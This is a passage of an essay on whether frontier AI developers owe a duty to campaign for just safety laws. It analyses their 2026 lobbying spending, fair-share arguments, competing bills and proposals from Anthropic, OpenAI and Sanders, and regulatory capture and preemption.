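A $20 million campaign would be large by the industry's standards. The watchdog Project On Government Oversight reviewed federal disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. Its *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts their combined spending on federal lobbying since the beginning of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026. It reports that they spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier.

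POGO's quarterly total is doubtful. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) adds up the companies' own filings, which show $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, for a total of $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, which make the companies hard to compare but don't obviously explain why POGO's total is higher.

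The figures below for the two developers' spending in 2026 come from Fortune (2026) for the first quarter, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) for the second, and the filings for the third.

| Developer | January–March | April–June | July–September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $1.97 million | $2.11 million | $5.64 million |
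| OpenAI | $1.02 million | $1.20 million | $1.53 million | $3.75 million |

Both companies are spending more than they used to. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. But its revenue was $16.3 billion in that half-year and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so it spent about 17 cents of every $1,000 it earned on federal lobbying. Larger companies spend more. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter. Anthropic could triple its lobbying spending without coming near any plausible limit on what the duty may cost.

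These figures don't show whether a company lobbied for or against regulation. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that listing a subject in a filing doesn't reveal a company's position on each part of a bill. Many of the subjects have little to do with dangerous models. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that Anthropic's list included children's online safety, export controls, the electricity costs of data centers and an executive order that renamed AI "superintelligence". OpenAI's list included both copyright and safety oversight.

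Brendan Steinhauser, an industry critic who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", though the same article acknowledges that some companies favor more oversight. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) repeats a more careful claim by Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, that companies were lobbying as much to deter regulation as to win government support for the industry. The filings don't show how much was spent on each side, so Anthropic's $5.64 million is the most it can have spent on federal lobbying for safety rules in those nine months, and the true amount may be much smaller. The filings also omit election spending and lobbying in the states.

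### When other developers refuse to help

Suppose a campaign for a just law needs $60 million, and three developers of equal size could each pay $20 million. One refuses. The other two can still pay $20 million each, leaving the campaign $20 million short, or pay $30 million each to fund it fully.

In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argues that people who do their part should not have to give up more than they would if everyone did theirs. On his view, each willing developer owes only $20 million. The third company's refusal to pay is already unfair, and increasing the others' bills because of it would make the unfairness worse.

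The philosopher David Miller reaches a similar conclusion with an example that Valentini describes. Five people are drowning in a lake, and each of five bystanders can rescue one. If some bystanders walk away, Miller thinks justice requires only one rescue from each of the others. He would base any duty to save a second person on humanity rather than justice. Anja Karnein disagrees in "Putting Fairness in Its Place" (2014), arguing that people who are willing to help do have a duty to cover the share of those who don't.

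Karnein's side seems right about the lake. The second person in the water has no part in the dispute between the bystanders, and letting her drown would not make the division of work fairer. Valentini accepts that a bystander may have a weighty duty to save her, though not a duty of justice. She adds that anyone who forced him to do it should apologize to him, and that any compensation should ideally come from the bystanders who left. Similarly, the two developers that paid $30 million would have a complaint against the third company, but not a good reason to abandon the public over $10 million, which is less than 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with $60 billion a year.

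Murphy's limit is designed to prevent unfair burdens, but it might also require too little of developers. If every developer sincerely asked Congress for the same law, one letter from each might be enough to pass it. On Murphy's view, no developer would then have to do more than write a letter, even if the others refused and passing the law took a long campaign.

The limit is least convincing for a developer that itself endangers people, because Murphy proposed it for duties to benefit others. If two factories poison a river and one refuses to stop, the other can't claim to have done its share by halving its own waste. A developer that keeps racing until a law allows it to stop is in a similar position. If a rival's refusal makes the campaign more expensive, the developer can cover the extra expense or stop racing, but it may not underfund the campaign and keep endangering people.

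It is also unclear how to calculate a fair share. Valentini leaves open whether shares should depend on people's capacities, how much they benefited from an injustice, or how much they helped to cause it. If the three developers had revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion, splitting the $60 million in proportion to revenue would make their shares $36 million, $18 million and $6 million. But if the smallest company had released the most dangerous model, it might owe more than $6 million.

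Valentini says that people may owe more than their fair share as a matter of justice if they have accepted a contract or role that requires it, like university staff whose jobs include covering for one another. Developers that start a joint campaign could likewise agree in advance that if one withdraws, the rest will cover its payments.

A conditional promise would protect a developer that worries about wasting its money. Valentini imagines a small country that sets aside part of its budget to help build just global institutions and delays its own construction projects, only for the other countries to withdraw. The country could have avoided this loss by promising to pay only once enough others had promised too. A developer that publicly offers $20 million if two rivals match it shows that it is willing to act, and it keeps its money if they refuse. It may still have to help in cheaper ways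 that don't depend on its rivals, such as testifying.

### How much choice the duty leaves

Rawls's duty is to assist in creating just institutions, which can be done in many ways. Valentini mentions that citizens might vote, support a political party, give money to activists, strike or engage in civil disobedience, depending on the case. A company can't vote, but it can testify, help draft a bill, share its test results with legislators or pay for a campaign. If two days of testimony would help as much as $20 million of advertising, the developer may choose the testimony.

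This freedom shrinks when a developer has something that nobody else can provide. Suppose a Senate committee will vote in ten days on a bill that requires a safety test, and the senators doubt that the test is practical. Only three companies have run it. None of them can excuse itself by saying that it prefers to support AI safety by funding university research, because the committee needs to know whether the test works.

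The duty also leaves some choice about when to act. In October 2026, TuttoTech described the Republican-led Congress as unwilling to limit AI companies and noted that newly elected members would take office in January. A developer with a draft bill in December could reasonably wait a few weeks. But a company that keeps waiting for the next election may never act. It should decide in advance how long it will wait and tell its critics the date.

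Waiting is sometimes justified even when it leaves people in danger for longer. Suppose a bill has a 20 percent chance of passing now and a 30 percent chance in two years, and the danger will last ten years. Trying now gives the public 0.2 × 10 = 2 years of protection on average, while waiting gives it 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 years. But if a failure now would not hurt the bill's later chances, the developer should try now and, if the bill fails, try again in two years. This gives the public 2 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 3.92 years of protection on average. A developer that wants to wait therefore needs a reason to think that a failure now would reduce the bill's later chances.

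## Choosing which rules to press for, and by what means

A developer that has set aside money and staff for a campaign still has to choose which law to ask for, and only a just law will fulfill its duty. The company is a poor judge of which laws are just, because its staff will tend to think the rules that cost the company least are the most sensible.

### Four tests for a rule

The original position offers a partial remedy. Someone choosing an AI law without knowing who she was might turn out to run the company that proposed it, to be a patient in a hospital that its model could shut down, to work for a small competitor, or to be a voter ten years later, when everyone knows more about the danger. She would want to ask four questions:

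- Does the rule bind the company that proposes it? The answer depends on what the company would have to do that it doesn't do already.
- Could the people exposed to the danger accept it? They need not demand that developers remove every risk, but they would want someone to have the power to act before a disaster.
- Could smaller developers live with it, including those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run?
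- Can the public revise it if it proves too weak, too strict or out of date?

The third question matters because some costs of regulation don't depend on a company's size. A $5 million yearly audit would take less than 0.01 percent of revenue for a developer that brings in $60 billion a year, but 1 percent for one that brings in $500 million. But a small company has no more right than a large one to endanger people. If a start-up's model could help someone make a biological weapon, the law should require a test, and the government could pay for it if the start-up can't.

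By December 2026, a developer in the United States could choose among several proposals. Companies' chief executives put forward two on the same day, and Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders put forward another.

| Proposal | What it could stop | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A model that poses an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
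| Amodei's five principles, 30 November | Release, training or internal use of a model that is too dangerous or has outpaced safeguards | The government |
| OpenAI's post, 30 November | Moving past a limit on capability without enough safeguards | Nobody named |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligent AI permanently, and other advanced development until new rules exist | A new cabinet-level agency |

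### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic sent its draft bill privately to members of Congress, and Politico obtained a copy. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would require developers to adopt safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents. Evaluators registered with the department would assess each developer periodically and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

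Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the draft bill as a legal version of the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework covers a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic far exceeds these thresholds, so the bill would bind it. But Anthropic already publishes a safety framework and risk reports, so the duty to publish them would mostly affect rivals that publish less. The bigger changes for Anthropic would be a legal duty to admit evaluators and the government's power to halt a model.

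That power is narrow and would cover only dangers from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even if Commerce officials thought such a danger was imminent, they would have to persuade a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the draft bars every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use.

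Anthropic had a particular reason to want such limits. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan account, reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes' warning and cut everyone off because it couldn't check its users' citizenship. Access returned on 1 July. Under the draft, officials would apparently have had to go to court before imposing such a ban. The bill would therefore restrict its sponsor, Anthropic, in some ways while protecting it from a power the government had just used against it.

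A company can reasonably ask for a hearing before officials shut down its product. It is less clear that people exposed to the danger could accept a requirement that the danger be "imminent". In the earlier example of 1,000 risky releases, a judge might find that no single release posed an imminent danger, however large the total risk became. If officials could assess models only one at a time, and intervene only when disaster was close, they would never address that total risk.

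The short list of dangers has a better justification. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026, predicts that a federal agency with the power to approve models would use that power to suppress what officials call misinformation. An agency that can act only on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would be less able to do that. But Congress could keep the list short and still let a judge halt a model over a less likely or less imminent catastrophe.

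Start-ups could accept the bill because it mostly exempts them, but it might exempt some that it should cover. A company with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget would be exempt from the framework's rules however dangerous its model was. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, prefer rules triggered by a company's size or spending to ones triggered by the computing power used in training. They note that OpenAI's small model o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, though it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in a 2024 California bill. Anthropic's framework requires a company to meet both kinds of trigger, so it has some of the same problem. Anthropic also proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year.

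A court can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't make the company recall copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. OpenAI made this point in October in a submission to California's governor, according to iXBT's *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*. A law requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy would in effect ban open-weight models, including harmless ones. A fairer rule would require companies to provide stronger evidence of safety before they release weights.

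The draft would also make the rules harder for the public to revise, because it would override state and local laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. If Congress then let the federal rules become outdated, states could not address the problem with their own laws in those areas.

### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei asks for much more than the bill requires. Under his first two principles, developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it, and public agencies or licensed outsiders would have to test it. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, says that under these principles the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable, subject to a defined administrative process. The third principle is embedded evaluators.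 A law would have to define their access closely because, according to thezvi, developers have so far given evaluators less than they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and regulators could extend the wait. Suppose each model helps to build the next and the work takes 120 days. Without a wait, a developer could produce about three generations a year. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 210 days and reduce the number to about 1.7. If AI then shortened the work to 30 days, the developer could produce about 12 generations a year without the wait but only about three with it. However fast the work became, a 90-day wait would limit the developer to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about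 six.

The wait would bind Anthropic, which according to InfoCom plans to try only 14 days for now. If each model took 30 days of work, a 14-day wait would still allow about eight generations a year. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, thinks even the longer periods are too short. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing in the proposal "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating". He is right if each generation is much more capable than the last, because the wait limits how often models improve, not how much they improve each time.

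Amodei's fifth principle might cover that gap by letting the government block training or use when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. People exposed to the danger have more reason to accept this than the draft bill, because the government could act before a disaster was close. But the principle's effect depends almost entirely on who sets the limits and how, which can't be settled in an outline.

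### Where the bill and the essay differ on preemption

A national law preempts state laws when it displaces them on the same matter. In the passage of his essay that thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. His company's October bill would set a ceiling on three subjects. It would prevent California from requiring stricter audits than Congress had, which Amodei's principles would normally allow.

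It is less clear that the bill contradicts what Anthropic said in June. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress* claims that it does, quoting Anthropic's earlier statement that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". But Anthropic's framework allowed Congress to displace state rules on testing, evaluators and related reports if the federal law was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The bill is consistent with the framework only if it meets that condition, which is doubtful because one option in the framework would let the government act whenever an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, even if the risk was not imminent.

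Anthropic changed its proposal on auditors too. In the draft, developers may pay their evaluators directly, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. In its 15 October submission to California, the company proposed paying them from a state-managed common fund. The fund is better for the public, because an evaluator who needs a developer's business has a reason to be lenient even if her fee doesn't depend on her findings.

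Developers can have honest reasons to want preemption. Filing different reports in several states costs money without making anyone safer. *Be It Enacted*, a proposal in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, would combine federal disclosure duties with a three-year bar on some state laws, to give the country time to think about harder questions. It would rely on existing liability law to deal with harm in the meantime.

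But state laws also give companies a reason to accept national ones. In its history of preemption, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that Congress rarely displaces state law without replacing it with a federal rule. Federal rules are most likely when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal one. If a developer wins preemption before a federal rule passes, it removes much of the pressure on its industry to accept one. A developer that wants a strong national rule should ask for that rule first and leave preemption until last, limited to the duties the rule replaces.

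### OpenAI's limits and the ban on superintelligence

In its post, OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The proposal therefore can't yet pass even the first test, because nobody can tell what OpenAI would have to stop doing.

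The post's suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It has the same weakness that Ball and Ramakrishnan found in counting training operations. A model often does better with more computing time per answer or better software around it, and neither necessarily changes how well the underlying model predicts text. Two systems with the same score could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

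The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's June framework set out preemption in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors on which everything else would depend. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI said that people around the world should decide the bounds of AI democratically, but that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. In its 2026 post, the company again leaves the decision to society without proposing a mechanism. OpenAI is more concrete in its submission to California, where it recommends yearly audits by independent bodies and technical checks when serious risks appear during training or internal use.

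The fourth proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sanders and Casar, has no company sponsor. According to their official summary, it would permanently ban developing superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency had established rules. A company that broke the ban could face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could face up to 20 years in prison.

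Sanders's bill would bind every developer and, if it worked, would protect people from superintelligence better than the others. Its main difficulty is its definition of superintelligence, which includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, this might cover models that millions of people already use, including models from small companies. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the bill's full text was not yet available when Sanders announced it. A more careful definition could solve much of the problem.

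Even a permanent ban is revisable, because Congress can repeal any statute. No legislature could undo superintelligence's escape from human control, so Sanders can fairly say that a ban leaves more decisions open than racing does. Amodei calls even a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes people can build it safely. The last reason matters most. People who share that belief will think a ban gives up cures and wealth for nothing, but those who doubt it have little reason to take a developer's word. A developer that opposes the ban should therefore show the public its evidence, and it could still support a new agency with the power to inspect and stop developers, including itself.

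### When to support a flawed bill

Every bill with a chance of passing will fail one of the tests to some extent. In *Congress Should Do Something*, from the summer of 2026, the legal researcher Charlie Bullock examined one such bill, the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would have created a federal system of licensed auditors and let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for what developers publish. Audits would take place every six months, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

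Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but concluded that Congress should not pass it as written. In return for federal rules on audits, disclosure and incidents, it would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating" AI development. No earlier preemption law used that phrase, so nobody could predict how many state laws the courts would strike down. He would have accepted an exchange in which the federal rules replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

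He compares the bill with what would probably happen without it, rather than with an ideal law. Suppose a flawed bill would prevent 3 units of harm a year for ten years, or 30 in total. If it failed, a better bill would have a 40 percent chance of passing two years later and would prevent 6 units a year for the remaining eight years. Waiting would then prevent 0.4 × 8 × 6 = 19.2 units on average, so a developer should support the flawed bill. But if the flawed bill also displaced state laws that would have prevented 2 units a year, its net benefit would be only 10 units, and the developer should wait for the better one.

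Such a sum leaves out a benefit that Bullock also cites in favor of federal rules. An agency that spends three years supervising audits learns how to regulate AI, which it can't do in the middle of an emergency. This favors passing weak rules early if Congress can strengthen them later. The Great American AI Act would have made strengthening them easier in one respect, because both its rules on developers and its bar on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

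A developer should be especially suspicious of flaws that benefit it in a bill it supports. If it says it accepts broad preemption only reluctantly, to get a safety law passed, it can offer to support the same bill with narrower preemption. If a legislator accepts the offer, the developer's response will be good evidence of whether it was ever reluctant. The developer should also publicly state the flaws in any bill it supports, so that its endorsement doesn't persuade legislators that no further work is needed.

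### Regulatory capture and Sacks's charge

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape public rules to serve themselves, though the rules are meant to regulate them. In the classic account, "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Capture can also make rules too weak. An airline might prefer an inspector who never grounds a plane to no inspector at all, because the inspections would reassure passengers.

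Sacks has accused Anthropic of the first kind since at least October 2025, when he wrote that the company was pursuing a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his later description of federal testing as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. He expects models to wait in line for approval while China moves ahead.

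Sacks made his fullest argument in a post on 13 September 2026, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission if their models frighten them. He said that refusing to slow down until they got their preferred rules would be a sign of "another bid for regulatory capture".

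Sacks is right that a developer that endangers people has a duty to be careful now, whatever Congress does. But he also tells the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence, and in the same post he objects to suspending antitrust law so that they can form a cartel. Antitrust law normally forbids competitors to agree to hold back a product. If the companies are not allowed to make such an agreement, the race between them continues, and a public rule could end it without any agreement between them.

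Anthropic's proposals fit poorly with the charge that it wants to crush start-ups. Jack Clark, one of its founders, replied in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The thresholds in the June framework exempt small companies. A start-up that outgrew them would face new costs, but by then it would have at least $500 million in revenue or a $1 billion research budget.

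Other critics worry about the second kind of capture. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, AI Futures Project researchers cited by Common Dreams, argue that scientists can't reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be. They fear that Amodei's plan would let companies continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". This is a more serious objection to the October draft than Sacks's, since that bill would give developers a public record of evaluations while making it very hard to halt a model.

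Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for "How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?" (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others. Asked how companies influence policy, 15 mentioned agenda-setting (shaping which problems officials think about), 13 direct advocacy, 10 influence over academic research, and nine control over information. These are the experts' opinions, and the study didn't measure how often companies succeed.

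*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Regulatory capture would explain this pattern, but so would legislators cautiously copying the only practices anyone had tried.

Opponents also question the evaluators' independence. Sacks says that METR has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, and Hot Air alleges personal and family connections throughout the AI safety movement. Neither shows that an evaluator has slanted a report, but a public rule shouldn't depend on trust in a small group of people who know one another. Anthropic suggests several protections in its framework, including disclosure of shareholdings, waiting periods before evaluators can take jobs with developers, and random assignment of highly rated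 evaluators. A developer that wants to answer the charge could insist that the bill itself include these protections.

A company's motives don't settle whether the rule it lobbies for is just. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, while bootleggers supported them because the laws removed their competition. The bootleggers' support didn't make the laws good or bad, but it gave legislators a reason to check whether someone had written the exceptions to suit bootleggers.

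### The democratic objection

Even a company that seeks a perfectly just rule may have too much power over whether that rule becomes law. In section 36 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says that a just constitution must protect the fair value of political liberty. Citizens with similar abilities and motivation should have roughly the same chance of gaining political office, whatever their class, and everyone needs a fair opportunity to influence what government does. An equal right to vote isn't enough. Rawls warns that political liberties lose much of their value when wealthier people are allowed to use their wealth "to control the course of public debate".

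He suggests remedying this by spreading property widely, using public money to support free discussion, and making political parties independent of private interests. He adds that when private contributions pay for parties and elections, the wishes of dominant interests constrain politics so much that the basic measures needed for just rule seldom get a proper hearing. A developer that funds candidates to create a just institution may therefore be weakening the political system that has to create it.

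Waheed Hussain and Jeffrey Moriarty go further in "Accountable to Whom?" (2018). The paper responds to the business scholars Guido Palazzo and Andreas Scherer, who want companies to join civic groups in democratic discussion about how to govern business. Hussain and Moriarty object that this treats a company as an authority that may supervise others, when it should be a functionary that carries out tasks and answers to the public for them. They argue that a company has no mandate to speak for citizens, since its managers answer to owners and have business goals. They would therefore give companies no role in policymaking and leave it to organizations that properly represent people.

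On this view, a developer that drafts a law for its own industry is like a contractor who writes the building code and then submits it for signature. The comparison is a little unfair because Congress can amend or reject the draft. Hussain and Moriarty also mainly criticize a process in which companies help to govern alongside civic groups, whereas a developer that petitions a legislature is asking someone else to govern it. But overworked congressional staff may accept a technical draft they lack the time or knowledge to rewrite, which would make the comparison nearly accurate.

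If companies had no political role, the public would lose knowledge that only the companies have. A legislator who wants to know whether a 90-day wait is practical has to ask people who have trained frontier models. So a natural reply to the democratic objection is that a company may inform the public and consent to rules, but may not buy influence or make threats.

The reply is largely sound, but its terms need to be more precise. A developer can control what legislators think without lying, for example by releasing ten test results favorable to its bill and withholding two unfavorable ones. To inform legislators properly, it must share the evidence against its position and give opponents the same access to that evidence. California's request for proposals in September 2026 is a good model. Anthropic and OpenAI both replied in writing to the same public authority, and readers could see that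 one wanted the state's attorney general to ask a court to halt dangerous models, while the other preferred to require developers to build and use shutdown mechanisms.

A company's consent is useful when it shows legislators that a rule is workable, but if they wait for it, the company has a veto. The company should say which parts of a bill it can comply with and what they would cost, and then accept that Congress may decide against it.

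Threats are harder to recognize. If a developer truthfully says that it can't afford to operate under a rule, it is giving a warning, and legislators need to hear it. If it could afford to stay but says it will leave to punish them, it is making a threat. Sacks raises a subtler case when he writes that demanding a regulatory framework as a condition of slowing down "will look like blackmail". Whether it is blackmail depends on what the developer is already obliged to do. A shopkeeper who offers to open on Sundays if the town repairs the road is bargaining, since he may close when he likes. A driver who offers to stop speeding on the same condition is making a threat, because he had no right to speed in the first place. A developer whose present conduct endangers strangers is in the driver's position, and should ask for the law without making its own caution conditional on getting it.

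Refusing to buy political influence can do harm. If opponents of a just bill spend $100 million on elections and its supporters spend nothing, the bill may fail and people may die as a result. Each side then does better by spending, regardless of what the other does, so election spending has the same structure as the original race. A developer in that position might be excused for spending, on the same terms that Heath and Singer allow a company to continue exploiting a market failure. It would have to support a law limiting everyone's election spending, including its own, and stop as soon as the law passed. But voters who see two groups of AI companies financing rival candidates may reasonably conclude that neither group should write the rules, which weakens the excuse.

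### Workable limits on means

A company can turn these arguments into a policy that its directors adopt and outsiders can check. The policy should first require the company to disclose what federal filings leave out. A developer could publish its position on each major provision of a bill, every amendment it requests, and its grants to research institutes and advocacy groups that work on AI policy. It should publish any draft bill the same day it sends it to Congress. Anthropic's October draft reached the public through Politico, so for a time the people it was meant to protect could not comment on terms that legislators were already reading.

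A company that publicly supports a rule can privately oppose it through a trade association. American tax rules generally require an association either to tell its members what share of their dues pays for lobbying or to pay a tax. If a developer pays $1 million in dues and 30 percent goes to lobbying, it has contributed $300,000 to whatever the association lobbies for. The developer should publish that figure and say openly when it disagrees with the association. If the association campaigns against a just safety rule and won't stop, the developer should withhold the lobbying share of its dues or leave.

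The safest limit on election spending is to give nothing to candidates, parties or groups that support or oppose them. Employees may still give their own money, as long as the company doesn't reward them for it or ask whom they supported. A board that thinks an opponent's spending forces it to respond should disclose each payment before the vote, name the bill at stake, and avoid groups that hide their donors or run ads on unrelated subjects. If a group uses an AI company's money to attack a candidate over immigration, voters can't tell that they are being asked to decide about AI.

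AI companies should also limit their role in drafting laws, because small choices of wording can decide what a law does. The word "imminent" might determine whether a judge can halt a model, and the phrase "specifically regulating" might determine whether a state law survives. A company may offer technical definitions and describe how a test works. If it writes a whole bill, it should mark every clause that would benefit it, such as preemption or a bar on action by other agencies, and attach the best alternative wording its critics have proposed. It should also give legislators its cost estimates in enough detail for a competitor or a university to check them. Congress would still rely on the company's knowledge, but it would know which clauses benefited the company and have alternatives to consider.

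## Judging whether a developer has done its part

A developer's record on regulation is usually mixed. OpenAI resisted a California safety law in 2025, then in 2026 asked the state to strengthen it. Anthropic endorsed the same law, but only after legislators had weakened it. Six questions make such records easier to compare.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Breach | Reasonable difference |
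|---|---|---|---|
| What did the company ask for? | Letters, draft bills and amendments that name a rule and someone to enforce it | Asking for nothing binding for years while its models endanger people | Preferring a national rule to a state one, and working for the national one |
| Would the rule bind the company? | A list of what it would have to start or stop doing | Seeking a rule that burdens rivals and exempts itself | Seeking a rule it already follows, because rivals don't |
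| What did it oppose? | Its position on each provision, and its trade associations' positions | Trying to defeat a just rule without offering a binding alternative | Objecting to a clause and proposing better wording |
| What did it spend, and on which side? | Lobbying costs for each bill, association dues, election payments | Paying to defeat a just bill or to punish its author | Spending little because testimony would help as much |
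| What did it give up? | Delays, lost business, political retaliation | Refusing a small sacrifice when lives are at stake | Refusing a ruinous one when its own conduct is safe |
| Did its position hold when a bill was close to passing? | Dated statements from before each vote and signature | Adding new conditions whenever legislators meet the old ones | Changing its mind after amendments or new evidence |

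A developer rarely breaches the duty by failing to support one bill, but working to defeat a just bill is much harder to excuse. If a company says it opposed a bill only because it wanted a better one, the best evidence for that claim is how hard it worked for the better one.

### Two letters about SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and undergo audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote letters about it on 21 August 2024, when it was close to passing.

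OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it opposed the bill because the federal government should regulate frontier AI. It argued that federal agencies know more about biological and nuclear weapons, and that states would compete with them for scarce experts. This is a reasonable argument for a federal law. But OpenAI named three bills in Congress that it supported, and none would have restrained it much. They backed the federal AI Safety Institute, wider access to computing for research, and AI education. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). A company that objects to a bill's design should be able to say which clauses it would change.

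Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It agreed that the federal government might be best placed to handle national security, but doubted that Congress would act in time. It also said that companies like itself could probably manage the cost of complying. This was useful to Newsom because other developers were telling him that the bill would drive companies out of California.

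But Anthropic never asked him to sign, and it had helped to weaken the bill. Several weeks earlier, it had offered its support only if legislators made a series of changes. They then removed a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. Anthropic described the result as about halfway between its own version and the original.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil wrote that Anthropic's first letter substantially mischaracterized several provisions. He agreed with the company that regulators were badly placed to write detailed technical rules. But he pointed out that its preferred remedy, making companies liable after a catastrophe, could do nothing about extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

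Anthropic's request for changes was a disagreement about the bill's design, since the company named the clauses it disliked and became more favorable when legislators changed many of them. Its failure to ask Newsom to sign the bill is harder to defend, because a clear request would have taken little more effort than the letter it sent. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, and nobody can know whether such a request would have changed his mind.

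### The 2025 attempt at preemption

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan. In *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*, Nguyen summed up one of the company's aims as freedom from state laws, "especially SB 1047", though Newsom had already vetoed that bill. In May, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the ban in a *New York Times* article in June and called for a national transparency standard. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

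A second attempt followed in the autumn, and the California Attorney General (2025) wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress about it on 21 November. Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, later wrote that companies couldn't complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that he also accused some of the companies asking for regulation in August 2026 of having tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year before.

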